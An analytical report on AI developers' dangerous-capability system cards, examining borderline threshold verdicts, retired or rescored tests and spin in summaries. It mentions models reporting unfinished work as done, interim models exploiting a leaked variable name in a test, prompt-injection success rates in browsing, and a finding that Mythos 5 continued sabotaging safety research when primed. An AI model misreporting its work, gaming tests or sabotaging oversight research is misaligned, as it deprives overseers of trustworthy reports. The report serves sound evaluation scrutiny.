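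An exact rank test shows how easily this could happen by chance. The testers rank all six teams from best to worst and add up the ranks of the three generalist teams. If a team's background made no difference, each of the 20 possible sets of ranks for those teams would be equally likely. The one-sided p-value is the share of these sets with a rank sum as low as the one observed, or lower:

$$p = \frac{\text{number of sets with rank sum} \le R}{\binom{6}{3}}$$

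The card does not give the position of the third generalist team. It cannot have come third, because it would then have beaten all the specialists too. That leaves three possibilities:

| Place of the third generalist team | Rank sum | Sets at least this favourable to generalists | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth | 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 | 2 of 20 | 0.10 |
| Fifth | 1 + 2 + 5 = 8 | 4 of 20 | 0.20 |
| Sixth | 1 + 2 + 6 = 9 | 7 of 20 | 0.35 |

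None of these is strong evidence that generalists with the model outperform specialists with the model. Even if every generalist team had outperformed every specialist team, the p-value would still have been 0.05. Anthropic concludes instead that access to Mythos 5 "nullified the difference in specialist knowledge", but six teams are far too few to show that there is no difference.

All six teams had the model, so the results can't show how much of the generalists' success came from Mythos 5 and how much from the task, the partner or the individual biologists. Adding more teams with the model would not solve this problem; some teams would have to work without it. The graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days to produce without AI. That suggests a large effect, but they made the estimate just after reading the finished plans and had no unaided team for comparison.

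The chemistry trial compared seven chemists who had the model with three who had only the internet, and Anthropic reports that the model gave the seven "significant uplift". Ten people can be enough to detect a very large effect. A one-sided rank test would give a p-value below 0.05 if the internet-only chemist did better in no more than two of the 21 possible pairings between the groups. Anthropic does not publish the individual scores in the card, so readers cannot check whether "significant" means statistically significant. The trial also had no group of leading specialists, so it could show that the model helps chemists but not that it can replace a leading specialist.

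In the biological trial, five teams of three worked with the model on catastrophic scenarios, and Anthropic describes no comparison group. The teams reported moderate to high uplift, but stress-testing found critical gaps in every plan. These gaps are evidence against a CB-2 finding, but the strength of that evidence depends on whether a team with a leading specialist would have avoided them in the same time.

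The evidence as a whole is inconclusive on CB-2. It shows that Mythos 5 can help experts, but not whether it can replace the rarest ones.

### A firm verdict on a borderline case

Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 "does not cross" the threshold. It called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models", placed Mythos 5 near the border, and said the model might now be able to substitute for world-class experts in a few areas. Readers of the full discussion will see how uncertain the verdict is. But the safety framework requires an answer about the threshold, and someone who records only that answer will record the same result for Mythos 5 as for a model far below the threshold.

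Anthropic did not take this verdict to mean that the model was safe. It added new safeguards to Fable 5, the version for general use, and, as *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains, launched it with almost all biology queries blocked. It took these precautions without giving the model a precautionary classification. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, a post on the forum LessWrong, takes this as a sign that developers already make many of their real decisions in a grey area below the threshold. It proposes intermediate warning levels based on how far a model reduces particular bottlenecks.

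Intermediate levels would let a developer record a borderline result as borderline. The difficulty would remain because an intermediate level also has a boundary, and the evidence may fall on either side of it. But a mistake would matter less, because the next step up would bring a smaller change in safeguards.

The extra safeguards limited what users could ask, but Anthropic kept its existing security controls against theft of the model. It wrote that a determined and well-resourced state would have a significant chance of gaining access to Mythos 5's unprotected biological abilities, for example by stealing the model. It rated the overall risk of catastrophe from new weapons as low, but higher than for any earlier model and with significant uncertainty.

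### The next verdict

In the card for Mythos 5.1, the successor to Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote, "We have determined that Mythos 5.1 does not cross the CB-2 threshold." This sounds firmer than the June verdict, although Anthropic also reported modest capability gains over Mythos 5.

Some of the new evidence did favour a firmer conclusion. Biology reviewers who had tested both models rated Mythos 5.1 as equal to or below Mythos 5. The median biology rating was 2 on a scale of 0 to 4, where 4 means help comparable to a world-leading expert's, and no reviewer gave a 4. Red-teamers found two further weaknesses, which Anthropic considered disqualifying. The model sometimes misrepresented the findings of real papers, and its laboratory plans ignored practical limits such as available space and staff.

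Anthropic also repeated the crop-disease exercise, this time with two specialist and three generalist teams. The specialists scored slightly higher, but this is weak evidence of a real difference. With only five teams, the one-sided p-value would have been 0.10 even if both specialist teams had outscored every generalist team. The graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of submission apart, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Frontier Design Group, which ran the exercise with Anthropic, concluded that generalists largely overcome the expertise gap in this scenario, and Anthropic agreed. Seven of nine participants said they could not have completed the task without the model, but this exercise, like the earlier one, had no team working without it for comparison.

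Outside reviewers of the published evidence agreed that Mythos 5.1 probably falls short of CB-2, but they objected to how Anthropic reached that verdict. It depended on very few experts. Only three rated the model's help with chemical weapons, and they disagreed sharply. Two rated it level with Mythos 5 and comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while the third gave it 0.

The reviewers also suspected weak elicitation in the RNA design task. Human participants had two to three hours, while the model had two hours of tool use and one million tokens. The reviewers estimated that the participants' resources were worth two to ten times as much as the model's. In another version of the task, Anthropic gave the model 24 hours, twice the tokens and reports from eight earlier attempts, and Mythos 5.1 improved on every measure. Some of that gain may come from the reports, but it is consistent with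 the reviewers' suspicion that the basic version understates the model's ability.

A further weakness is that the red-teamers used an earlier, helpful-only version of the model, which Anthropic suspects had more pronounced flaws than the final model. Since those flaws were the main reason for the verdict, testing a weaker version makes a finding of "below" more likely. Anthropic says that the same flaws are easy to see in the final model, but that using the earlier version modestly reduces its confidence.

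Finally, the reviewers wanted an outside body to check the verdict. METR spent ten working days testing Mythos 5.1's ability to do AI research, and Anthropic included METR's findings in the card. The card includes no comparable assessment for chemical and biological weapons. Dyno graded the RNA task and Frontier Design Group helped with the team exercise, but neither reported on whether the evidence as a whole justified the conclusion.

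### Astra and critical cyber capability

OpenAI started from the opposite default with its model Astra. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), the company said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. It had preliminary test results and expert opinions and was still assessing the model, but it paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. It also began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, including in training.

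A model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. On 1 September, OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it now believed Astra met this threshold. The company had delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened its protections.

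Between the two announcements, OpenAI collected better evidence. Its experts asked Astra to break into a widely used browser and an operating system, and supervised the attempts without giving hints. After 29 hours, Astra broke into a version of the browser that turned out to lack some of its usual protections. It needed another 12 hours to break into the official release. It broke into the operating system within 12 hours.

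Even so, the evidence did not cover the whole definition, which calls for "many" targets rather than two. Irregular, a security company that tested Astra for OpenAI, found that the model solved 86 of 226 realistic challenges, while OpenAI's previous model solved 34. Astra's successes included attacks on browsers, phones and cloud databases, which suggests that its abilities are broad. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. OpenAI resolved the doubt by classifying the model as Critical.

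The Astra and Mythos 5 cases differ partly because of their subjects. A cyberattack either works on the test machine or it doesn't, so OpenAI could confirm that Astra had done what the definition describes, at least in some cases. Anthropic's evidence was written plans and expert opinions. The companies also treated missing evidence differently. OpenAI inferred from strong results on some systems that Astra could succeed on many, while Anthropic did not infer from strong results on some parts of the CB-2 problem that Mythos 5 could handle the whole.

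### What "does not reach" rests on

OpenAI is much less cautious elsewhere in the Astra card, where it states without qualification that Astra does not reach the High threshold for AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up AI research. The company ran five tests, but in the text of that section it compares only one score with an indicative threshold.

In this test, Astra had to find the causes of 41 real bugs in OpenAI's research experiments, which had taken experienced researchers hours or days to solve. It scored 78.05%, or 32 of 41, with a 95% Wilson interval of 63% to 88%. OpenAI says this is below the indicative threshold but does not give the threshold in the text, so readers cannot tell how well the result supports that finding. The result would clearly support it if the threshold were 90%, which is above the interval, but would be inconclusive if the threshold were 85%, which is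 inside it.

The discussion of the other tests does little to support the verdict. OpenAI says Astra "performs strongly" at writing efficient code for its own hardware and outperforms the previous model at speeding up the training of a small language model. It adds that the small task does not demonstrate an ability to run training at the largest scale, which is a sensible reason to be cautious about a high score. For the remaining two tests, on improving existing models and on data science competitions, it describes the method but gives the results only in charts.

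OpenAI also notes that Astra still solves only some of the difficult debugging problems. That would be a strong argument if the High level required a model to solve nearly all of them, but the section does not define the level or explain how the five tests relate to it. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group may have seen better evidence in the internal report, but the published evidence does not justify saying without qualification that Astra "does not reach" the High level.

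Anthropic explains its equivalent verdict on Mythos 5 in more detail, though outsiders cannot check all of it. Its threshold for AI research is met if models could replace all its researchers at competitive cost, or if automation has dramatically sped up progress. Anthropic's main argument is that its staff used Mythos 5 extensively and found it was not close to replacing them. To support this, it describes failures from a sample of 886 everyday uses. In 41, the model stated an unverified guess as fact, and in 16 it reported work as finished or checked when it was not.

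For the second condition, Anthropic relies on unpublished internal measures and an index that combines many benchmarks. Mythos 5 scored 161.3 on the index, with a 95% interval of 157.3 to 165.4. This was about as far above the long-term trend as Mythos Preview, so Anthropic saw no sign of further acceleration. With an interval eight points wide, a small acceleration would be hard to detect. Anthropic acknowledges that its automated tests can no longer rule out dramatic acceleration, so its verdict depends on other evidence and a good deal of judgment.

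### When companies choose precaution

Precautionary classification began well before Astra. In May 2025, Anthropic applied stronger protections, called ASL-3, to Claude Opus 4 while still uncertain whether the model had crossed the threshold, as gentic.news notes in *Anthropic's CB-2 gap shows biorisk*. In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity, again before the company had settled what the model could do.

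The recent verdicts show how unevenly the two companies apply this principle:

| Threshold and model | Verdict | Default when in doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known weapons (CB-1), Mythos 5 | Treated as over | Over |
| Anthropic, new weapons (CB-2), Mythos 5 | Not over | Under, with extra safeguards |
| Anthropic, automated AI research, Mythos 5 | Not over | Under |
| OpenAI, biology, High, Astra | Treated as over | Over |
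| OpenAI, biology, Critical, Astra | Not over | Under |
| OpenAI, cybersecurity, Critical, Astra in August | Cannot rule out | Stronger safeguards during testing |
| OpenAI, AI self-improvement, High, Astra | Not over | Under |

One possible, sceptical explanation is that companies are cautious when caution adds little burden. By 2026, Anthropic already had safeguards for CB-1 and OpenAI had them for models rated High in biology, so treating another model as over the threshold required little new work. Classifying a model at a higher level for the first time may mean new security, delays and limits on the company's own research.

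The Astra cyber case counts against this view, because OpenAI accepted weeks of disruption before it was sure. Some of the negative verdicts may also reflect clearer evidence. For example, Astra scored at most two-thirds of the indicative threshold on two of the four Critical biology tests. Seven verdicts from two companies are not enough to separate the effect of the evidence from the effect of a verdict's consequences for the developer. A developer could make its choice easier to judge by stating the default verdict for each threshold before testing.

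### What precaution does to the published evidence

A developer that applies safeguards as a precaution can also end up publishing less. Anthropic, for example, may give less detail on a threshold once the safeguards for it are in place. This frees specialists to work on capabilities where the decision is still open. Collecting better evidence may also require expensive trials that would not affect the release.

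It still matters to outsiders whether the model really crossed the threshold. Safeguards adequate for a model just over the threshold may not be adequate for one far beyond it, but both get the same verdict of "treated as over". A company that never finds out whether its precaution was necessary also cannot learn which test scores correspond to real danger. OpenAI at least leaves open whether Astra really crossed the threshold for its High classification in biology.

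Precautionary verdicts can also pass from one model to the next. In its summary of the Mythos 5.1 findings, Anthropic repeats its doubt about CB-1 and notes that the model is generally more capable than earlier models it had "conservatively treated" as over the threshold. That is a sound reason to keep the safeguards. But Anthropic had placed those earlier models over the threshold only as a precaution, so a long series of such verdicts may contain no finding that any model has the capability.

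Anthropic still publishes automated results for CB-1. For example, scores on its two long virology tasks went from 0.77 and 0.91 for Mythos 5 to 0.81 and 0.87 for Mythos 5.1. Results can also disappear when a company considers a model under the threshold. In June, Anthropic's automated tests of AI research no longer affected the verdict, but it still ran them to allow comparison with earlier models. It did not run them for Mythos 5.1.

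## Tests that are dropped, replaced or run differently

Developers often change their tests, usually for good reasons. Models become too capable for old tests, and testers find mistakes in them. But a change can also remove an ambiguous result before anyone writes a summary. If a developer replaces a test on which its models score close to the indicative threshold, or changes how it calculates the score, readers may see only the new, clearer number. Medical researchers call this outcome switching, which means reporting a different measure from the one planned or used before.

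### Outcome switching in medicine

Before a clinical trial starts, the researchers should register the outcomes they will measure and name the main one, called the primary outcome. Otherwise they could measure many things and report whichever looked best. Suppose a treatment does nothing, and a trial tests it on 12 independent outcomes at the usual 5% level. The chance of at least one statistically significant result is

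$$1 - 0.95^{12} \approx 0.46$$

Outcomes in real trials tend to overlap, which lowers the figure, but it is still far above 5%.

*COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) checked how well five leading medical journals enforced the rule. It covered all 67 trials that the journals published over six weeks in late 2015. For each trial, the team compared the outcomes in the published report with those in the protocol from before the trial began, or in the public registry if they could find no such protocol. The team counted openly declared changes as correct reporting, because there are often valid reasons to change an outcome.

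The 67 trials had 97 planned primary outcomes, of which 76% were reported correctly, and 818 planned secondary outcomes, of which only 55% were reported. Another 365 outcomes, more than five per trial, were added without disclosure. Fifty-eight of the trials (87%) had discrepancies that called for a correction.

These figures measure undeclared changes, not bias, because the team did not judge motives or ask whether each change made the treatment look better. They cite an earlier review of similar studies, eight of which had examined the direction of the changes. In those eight, outcome switching favoured statistically significant outcomes in half the trials.

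Goldacre and colleagues then sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials. The journals published 23 of the letters, but the *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every one they received. Both said they lacked the space to report every planned outcome, although the trial reports included hundreds of unplanned ones. The *New England Journal* added that interested readers could compare the documents themselves, which had taken the team between one and seven hours per trial. Editors at *Annals of Internal Medicine* made the better objection that a planned outcome can turn out to be a poor one, and wrote that pre-specification "is not an altar at which to worship". The rule already allows for this, because researchers may change an outcome as long as they say so.

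The team could do this work because trial registries keep dated records of what researchers planned. Someone checking a system card usually has only the developer's earlier cards for comparison.

### One virology test in two forms

SecureBio's virology troubleshooting test, which OpenAI used for Astra, has had an easier and a harder version. OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini system card* (April 2025) reports results on an early version with 350 multiple-choice questions, each with one correct answer. All the models tested scored above the average human baseline of 40%.

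*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) examined this result as part of a wider comparison of cards. On the single-answer form, o3 and the older model o1 both scored 59%, so o3 appeared to be no better at virology. After OpenAI published the card, SecureBio recommended a harder form, in which the model has to identify every correct answer. When SecureBio tested both models on that form, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

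| Form of the test | o1 | o3 | Difference | Approximate 95% interval for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One correct answer | 59% | 59% | 0 points | −7 to 7 points |
| All correct answers | 35% | 44% | 9 points | 1.5 to 16.5 points |

The intervals treat each score as coming from a separate sample of questions (350 for the first form and 322 for the second). The tie on the first form did not show that the models were equally able, because the intervals were compatible with a real gap of seven points in either direction. Reed and colleagues suggest that the easier form may also have been close to saturation.

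The choice of test version hid how much o3 had improved, but not how capable it was. Human experts averaged about 22% on the harder version, so o3 was ahead of them on both. OpenAI had also warned in the card that its models were "on the cusp" of helping novices create known biological threats. A hidden improvement matters more when a developer argues that a new model needs little new testing because it is no more capable than the last one.

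OpenAI did not conceal its choice, since it stated which form it had used, and it could not have followed advice that SecureBio had not yet published. Four months later, in its GPT-5 card, OpenAI told readers that it had moved to the harder form on SecureBio's recommendation. In the April card, however, it did not warn that the easier form might affect the comparison between models, although it clearly explained this kind of problem for its rewritten version of ProtocolQA.

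Readers can't convert scores from the old form to the new one with a simple formula, because the change lowered o3's score by 15 points and o1's by 24. Anyone who wants to compare an older model with a newer one has to run both on the same form.

The number of attempts can matter as much as the wording of the questions. When evaluating GPT-5, OpenAI reran some older models on its cyber range, a set of exercises in which a model tries to break into a simulated network. ChatGPT agent, an earlier OpenAI system that can use tools, had originally failed one of the simpler exercises in all 16 attempts. In the rerun, OpenAI allowed 30 attempts, and the system succeeded once. If its true success rate was one in 30, it would fail 16 times in a row about 58% of the time, so the original failures were weak evidence that it could not do the exercise. OpenAI explained that the higher score came from the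 extra attempts, so that readers would not mistake it for an improvement in the system.

### Two retired biology tests

With Astra, OpenAI retired two of the three tests it had used for the Critical level in biology and added three new ones. It published Astra's scores on the retired tests one last time, partly to explain what was wrong with them.

In the first test, the model saw five candidate proteins and had to work out which would bind to a target, without being told that only one did. OpenAI's indicative threshold was 30%. Astra scored 0.0%, which appears reassuring given that its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored 7.6%, also well below the threshold.

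However, a program that always named one candidate at random would be right 20% of the time, so ignorance of biology alone is unlikely to explain a score of zero. Astra may usually have named several candidates, or none. The test's designers had also chosen convincing wrong candidates, which could have misled it.

OpenAI found another problem when it read records of its models' work. Some interim versions had discovered from a variable name containing "single_true" in the test environment that there was only one right answer. A model that noticed this could name just one candidate and score about 20% by luck, ten points short of the threshold. Without that clue, a model could rank the right protein first and still lose the point by naming a second.

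A leak like this can only raise a score, so it does not directly explain Astra's zero. But it shows that the score depended heavily on whether the model knew how many proteins to name, which has little to do with designing a pathogen. The test could have given zero to a model with the dangerous ability or 20% to a model without it, so Astra's score below the threshold is no evidence of safety.

The same flaw weakens a conclusion OpenAI drew in April 2026. It reported scores of 3.46% for GPT-5.4, 0.4% for GPT-5.5 and 0.0% for GPT-5.5 Pro on this test, and concluded that GPT-5.5 had "minimal capability" to tell the true binders from the false ones. Those scores counted a task as solved if any of four attempts succeeded. Naming a random protein on each attempt would have solved about 59% of the tasks. The test could not support such a confident conclusion, although nobody outside OpenAI had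 much reason to doubt it at the time.

In the second retired test, the model designed DNA sequences to attract certain proteins, and OpenAI compared its designs with those of Ledidi, a freely available program. Astra's designs won in 11.27% of 550 tasks, and GPT-5.6 Sol's won in 13.7%, a difference well within sampling error. The threshold had been 90%. OpenAI dropped the test because the test scored designs with BPNet, another AI model that predicts binding, instead of laboratory measurements, and OpenAI expected that a future model might score well by imitating BPNet's mistakes. For the same reason, a low score shows only that BPNet predicted weaker binding for Astra's designs, which is only slight evidence of limited ability.

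OpenAI had also changed the thresholds. In April they were 50% for the protein test and 80% for the DNA test, but in the Astra card OpenAI gave the past thresholds as 30% and 90%. The change didn't affect these results, since every score was far below both versions. But a score of 40% on the protein test would have been below the April threshold and above the one in the Astra card. Readers therefore need to know when and why a threshold changed, just as they do when a test changes.

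Otherwise, OpenAI handled the retirement well. It had begun working on replacements before it tested Astra. It also explained the flaws and reported results for both Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol on the old tests and on some of the new ones. The old tests had suggested that Astra was no better than its predecessor, but the new results were mixed. Astra scored 0.40 and GPT-5.6 Sol 0.30 on a test of how changes to a protein affect its function, while Astra scored 0.42 and GPT-5.6 Sol 0.43 on a test about how viruses enter cells.

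### Retired tests without a last score

OpenAI published less about the cyber tests it retired at the same time. It dropped its Capture the Flag challenges, in which a model has to break into a system to find hidden text, and CVE-Bench, which tests models on known flaws in web applications. Its reason was saturation, which readers could partly check because GPT-5.6 Sol had already scored 96.7% on the Capture the Flag challenges.

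The third test, VulnLMP, was a more important loss. OpenAI used it to see whether a model could find and exploit unknown flaws in widely used software over several days. In its card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI called the model's failure to produce a complete working attack "evidence against classifying it as Critical", and had said much the same about GPT-5.5. For Astra, OpenAI replaced VulnLMP with other automated tests and with attacks on real software under expert supervision. In the section on Astra's cyber abilities, it gives no final VulnLMP score and does not explain what was wrong with the test.

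Readers therefore cannot compare Astra with its predecessors on the test that helped justify rating them below Critical. But OpenAI rated Astra as Critical, so dropping the test did not make the model look safer, and the new evidence was more direct. The change would have been much harder to defend if OpenAI had rated Astra below Critical.

In August 2025, OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 20 problems that had each delayed its own staff by more than a day. GPT-5 scored 2%, the highest of any model, and OpenAI concluded from this and other tests that it did not reach the High threshold for AI self-improvement. OpenAI later found that some of the problems were impossible to solve under the test conditions. It announced this when it replaced the test for GPT-5.6 but did not say how many problems were affected, so readers cannot tell how much the flawed problems lowered GPT-5's score.

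### A more revealing measure of RNA design

A developer can keep a test unchanged but get different results by changing how it is scored. In Anthropic's RNA design task, the model is given measurements of some RNA sequences, predicts the scores of others, and then designs new ones. Anthropic used to report both the correlation between the model's predictions and the true values across all the test sequences and the score of the model's single best design.

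In the June card for Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that two other measures were better at separating its most recent models, the correlation for only the top 5% of sequences and the median score of all the model's designs. The first is closer to what a designer needs, because someone looking for an unusually effective sequence gains little from accurate predictions about poor ones. The second shows whether a model designs well consistently or produced one good design by chance.

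When recent models also saw reports and scores from earlier attempts, their results on the old prediction measure hardly changed or became slightly worse, but Mythos 5 improved markedly on the new one. Anthropic suggests that the models used the information to focus on the best sequences at the expense of the rest. A reader who saw only the old measure would have concluded that Mythos 5 learned little about prediction from earlier attempts.

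Anthropic published both sets of measures but kept its benchmarks for notable capability on the old ones. It wanted consistency with earlier cards and a fair comparison with the 57 human participants, whose incentives had been tied to the old measures. This choice is reasonable and prevents Anthropic from moving a benchmark after seeing a model's score. But the measures that best distinguish its newest models have no benchmark, so no score on them can lead to a finding of notable capability.

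The benchmarks use the average of the model's eight attempts. Mythos 5 passed the first benchmark on design but not the second, which required its average to beat the best human. One of the eight attempts did beat the best human design, so the model would have passed the second benchmark if it had been based on the best attempt. The average is a fairer measure of typical ability, but the best attempt matters more if a user can make and test many designs.

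### Safeguards on or off

A test can also give very different results depending on whether the model's safeguards are active. In SecureBio's tests of GPT-5, the model with safeguards refused every prompt in the agent tasks and long written tasks, while the helpful-only version substantially outperformed experienced human participants on the agent tasks. Someone who saw only the first result could not tell whether the model lacked the ability or was refusing to use it.

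A model may still refuse requests after the filters around it are switched off, as GPT-5.5 often did. According to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, a helpful-only model has neither the filters nor the learned tendency to refuse.

In *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) at the research organisation FAR.AI argue that developers should publish test results both with and without safeguards. Tests without safeguards show how much harm could follow if someone bypassed the protections or stole the model, while tests with them show whether the protections work. To illustrate why both are needed, the researchers tested OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o on public chemistry questions. The two models had about the same knowledge, scoring 70–75%, but when the researchers turned the questions into realistic dangerous requests, GPT-4o complied with half of them and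 o1 with fewer than 15%.

Bowen and colleagues reviewed what developers had published by July 2025 and found that most reported results either with safeguards on or for "low-refusal" versions of their models, but not both. OpenAI reported both for o1. Anthropic reported only low-refusal results for Claude 3 and 3.5, and Google reported only results with safeguards on for Gemini 1.5. Meta published little more than a statement that it had not found that Llama 3.1 meaningfully helped attackers, and DeepSeek reported no safety tests for R1.

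A second survey from the same month, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), similarly found that only two of seven developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, had tested a helpful-only model. Two of the others mentioned no such version, and three reported no dangerous-capability tests at all. These surveys cover models that are now old, but Anthropic and OpenAI still used helpful-only versions in 2026, for Mythos 5 and Astra.

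Even a helpful-only version does not always show a model's full ability. On SecureBio's test of knowledge about human pathogens, the helpful-only GPT-5 scored 42.9% and the ordinary version scored 53.7%. The helpful-only o3 also scored about 12 points lower than the ordinary one. The extra training may have weakened the models in other ways, or the two versions may have come from different stages of development. For its new Critical-level tests, OpenAI ran both versions of Astra on several tasks. The ordinary version scored higher on the protein-function test, and OpenAI put that score in its table. Reporting the higher score is safer when the aim is to rule out a capability.

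### Selective disclosure on a public leaderboard

The best-documented case of a developer choosing among several results comes from general AI benchmarks. Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed two million of these comparisons, covering 243 models, and found that the organisers had allowed a few large companies to test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Meta had 27 private versions on the site in the month before it released Llama 4.

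Choosing the highest of many scores inflates the result even if every version is equally good. Each score contains some random error, and the highest score has probably been raised by it. With 27 equally good versions and independent errors, the highest score will be about two standard errors too high on average. Singh and colleagues confirmed with simulations and their own submissions that companies could gain from this practice.

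Several of the researchers disclosed that they worked for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. They had begun asking questions in November 2024, after noticing that the site showed one of their models less often than its rivals. The next month, the organisers published a policy promising consistent treatment, but the researchers still saw differences and carried out the full study. They recommended that the organisers publish every score permanently and limit each company to a fixed number of private versions, such as three at a time. Other researchers still cite the findings as a reason to distrust such rankings, for example in *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026).

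When testing for a dangerous capability, a developer that wanted to avoid stricter safeguards would instead choose the lowest score. If it ran five separate tests of 100 questions on a model whose true score was 50%, the lowest result would be about six points too low on average. That could easily move a borderline model below a threshold. The leaderboard study shows that companies have chosen among results when the rules allowed it and a good score was valuable, but it is not evidence that they have done so in safety testing.

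### Telling retirement from concealment

Four questions help separate a legitimate change from one that hides an awkward result. They apply to new measures and new test conditions as well as retired tests.

A developer that drops or replaces a test should give a specific reason that others can check. "Saturated" is a good reason if the published scores show it, while "replaced by better tests" gives readers very little information.

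The developer should also have decided on the change before it saw the new model's results. This is hard to verify from outside, because a developer can claim to have planned a change without having published the plan. The rule also needs exceptions. OpenAI could only discover the leaked variable name by reading what its models had done, and forcing it to keep using a broken test would make its reports worse. When a developer finds a flaw late, it should explain how it found the flaw and whether the flaw could have raised or lowered earlier scores.

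Running the old and new tests on the same model lets readers see how much of a change in score comes from the test. One model is not enough, because in the virology case the change in the test's form affected o1 and o3 differently.

Finally, the developer should publish the last result on the old test. Otherwise, nobody can tell whether the new model was close to crossing the threshold.

| Change | Specific reason | Decided before results | Old and new run on the same model | Last result published |
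|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, harder virology form, GPT-5 | Yes | Not stated | Yes, on o1 and o3 | Not for GPT-5 |
| OpenAI, two Critical biology tests, Astra | Yes | Work on replacements began earlier | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI, Capture the Flag and CVE-Bench, Astra | Yes | Not stated | Yes, on GPT-5.6 | Not for Astra |
| OpenAI, VulnLMP, Astra | No | Not stated | Yes, on GPT-5.6 | Not for Astra |
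| Anthropic, RNA measures, Mythos 5 | Yes | No, it learned from earlier results | Yes | Yes, old measures still in use |

A failure on one of these points does not prove concealment. Anthropic chose its new RNA measures after seeing results, but the new measures made its newest models easier to tell apart, and it kept the old measures, so readers lost no information. VulnLMP does worst in the table, yet OpenAI gave Astra the highest possible rating. The worrying case is a developer that gives a vague reason for dropping or changing a test, leaves out the last score, and then concludes that the model is below the threshold.

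## What the summary leaves out of the full report

Even if a developer chooses good tests and publishes every score, readers may get the wrong impression if the summary is more favourable than the rest of the card. Abstracts in medical journals can have the same problem, and researchers have measured how common it is.

### Spin in medical trials

In *Reporting and interpretation of randomized controlled trials with statistically nonsignificant results*, Boutron and colleagues (2010) looked for spin in reports of 72 clinical trials whose main result was not statistically significant. They defined spin as reporting that, whatever the motive, highlights a treatment's benefit despite such a result or distracts readers from the result. Spin was more common in conclusions than in results sections, both in the abstracts (58% against 38%) and in the main texts (50% against 29%). It also appeared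 in 18% of the titles.

*"Spin" in wound care research* quotes a passage in which Boutron and colleagues wrote that spin may come from ignorance or unconscious bias as well as from an intention to deceive.

Spin can be more common in the main text of articles than in their abstracts. *Level and Prevalence of Spin in Published Cardiovascular Randomized Clinical Trial Reports* found spin in 57% of the abstracts of 93 trials and in 67% of the main texts. It is less common for an abstract to draw a stronger conclusion than its own article. *Spin in Published Reports of Tinnitus Randomized Controlled Trials* found this in 11 of 87 reports (13%).

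Spin can mislead experts too. In an experiment described in The ASCO Post's *Abstract 'Spin' Affects Interpretation of Trial Outcome*, Boutron and other researchers gave 300 clinicians a trial abstract with or without spin. The clinicians had run, published or reviewed trials, but those who read the version with spin rated the treatment as more beneficial.

Authors may stress a favourable secondary result when the main one is disappointing, or leave out a limitation they admit elsewhere. They may also treat an inconclusive result as proof that two treatments are equally good, which *Deficient Reporting and Interpretation of Non-Inferiority Randomized Clinical Trials in HIV Patients* lists as a form of spin. AI developers may be especially prone to this mistake because they usually hope to find that a new model is no less safe than the old one.

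### The Fable 5 and Mythos 5 card

The Centre for AI Security and Safety at Simula, a Norwegian research institute, looked for overly favourable reporting in Anthropic's June system card. Its researchers compared the card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google, and assessed how transparent and verifiable the reporting was. They did not test the models. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Simula's overview of the work, says that Anthropic disclosed three safety regressions "quietly beneath a reassuring headline". The researchers call this the clearest sign that Anthropic presented the model as better than the evidence shows.

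The strongest of the three examples concerns prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that an AI agent reads. In the executive summary, Anthropic says that Mythos 5 performs "broadly comparably" to two earlier models, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview. It highlights a record result on a benchmark from Gray Swan, a security company. The body of the card has results for four settings:

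| Setting | Mythos 5 | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.8 | In the executive summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan benchmark, chance of a successful attack within 100 attempts | 4.8% | 6.1% | 9.6% | Yes, as the best result yet |
| Coding, share of attacks that succeed | 0.41% | 0.0% | 2.09% | Yes, as between the two |
| Computer use, share of attacks that succeed | 0.46% | 0.32% | 5.11% | Yes, as between the two |
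| Web browsing, share of attacks that succeed | 6.5% | 2.0% | 0.5% | No |

The figures for coding, computer use and browsing include the safeguards in use at the time. Browsing is the only setting in which Mythos 5 did worse than both earlier models, and the only one Anthropic left out of the summary. Attackers succeeded at least once in 25 of 129 browsing scenarios with Mythos 5 and in eight with Mythos Preview, a gap that sampling error would not easily explain. On the Gray Swan benchmark, by contrast, Anthropic's models had been at or near the best possible score for several releases, so a new record is weak evidence of progress.

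Highlighting the record and omitting the browser result fits the definition of spin, whatever the reason. Anthropic may have considered the problem solved because updated safeguards stopped every browser attack in the test, but it had not yet deployed those safeguards when it published the card.

Simula also reports that Mythos 5 is about seven times more likely than older models to compromise safety research. The UK AI Security Institute found rates of 14% for Mythos 5, 2% for Mythos Preview and 1% for two Opus models. It got these figures by giving each model a record of work in which the model appeared to have already begun sabotaging the research, then checking whether it continued. Without such a record, Mythos 5 never sabotaged the research. Simula omits this condition from its overview, which makes the finding sound worse than it was.

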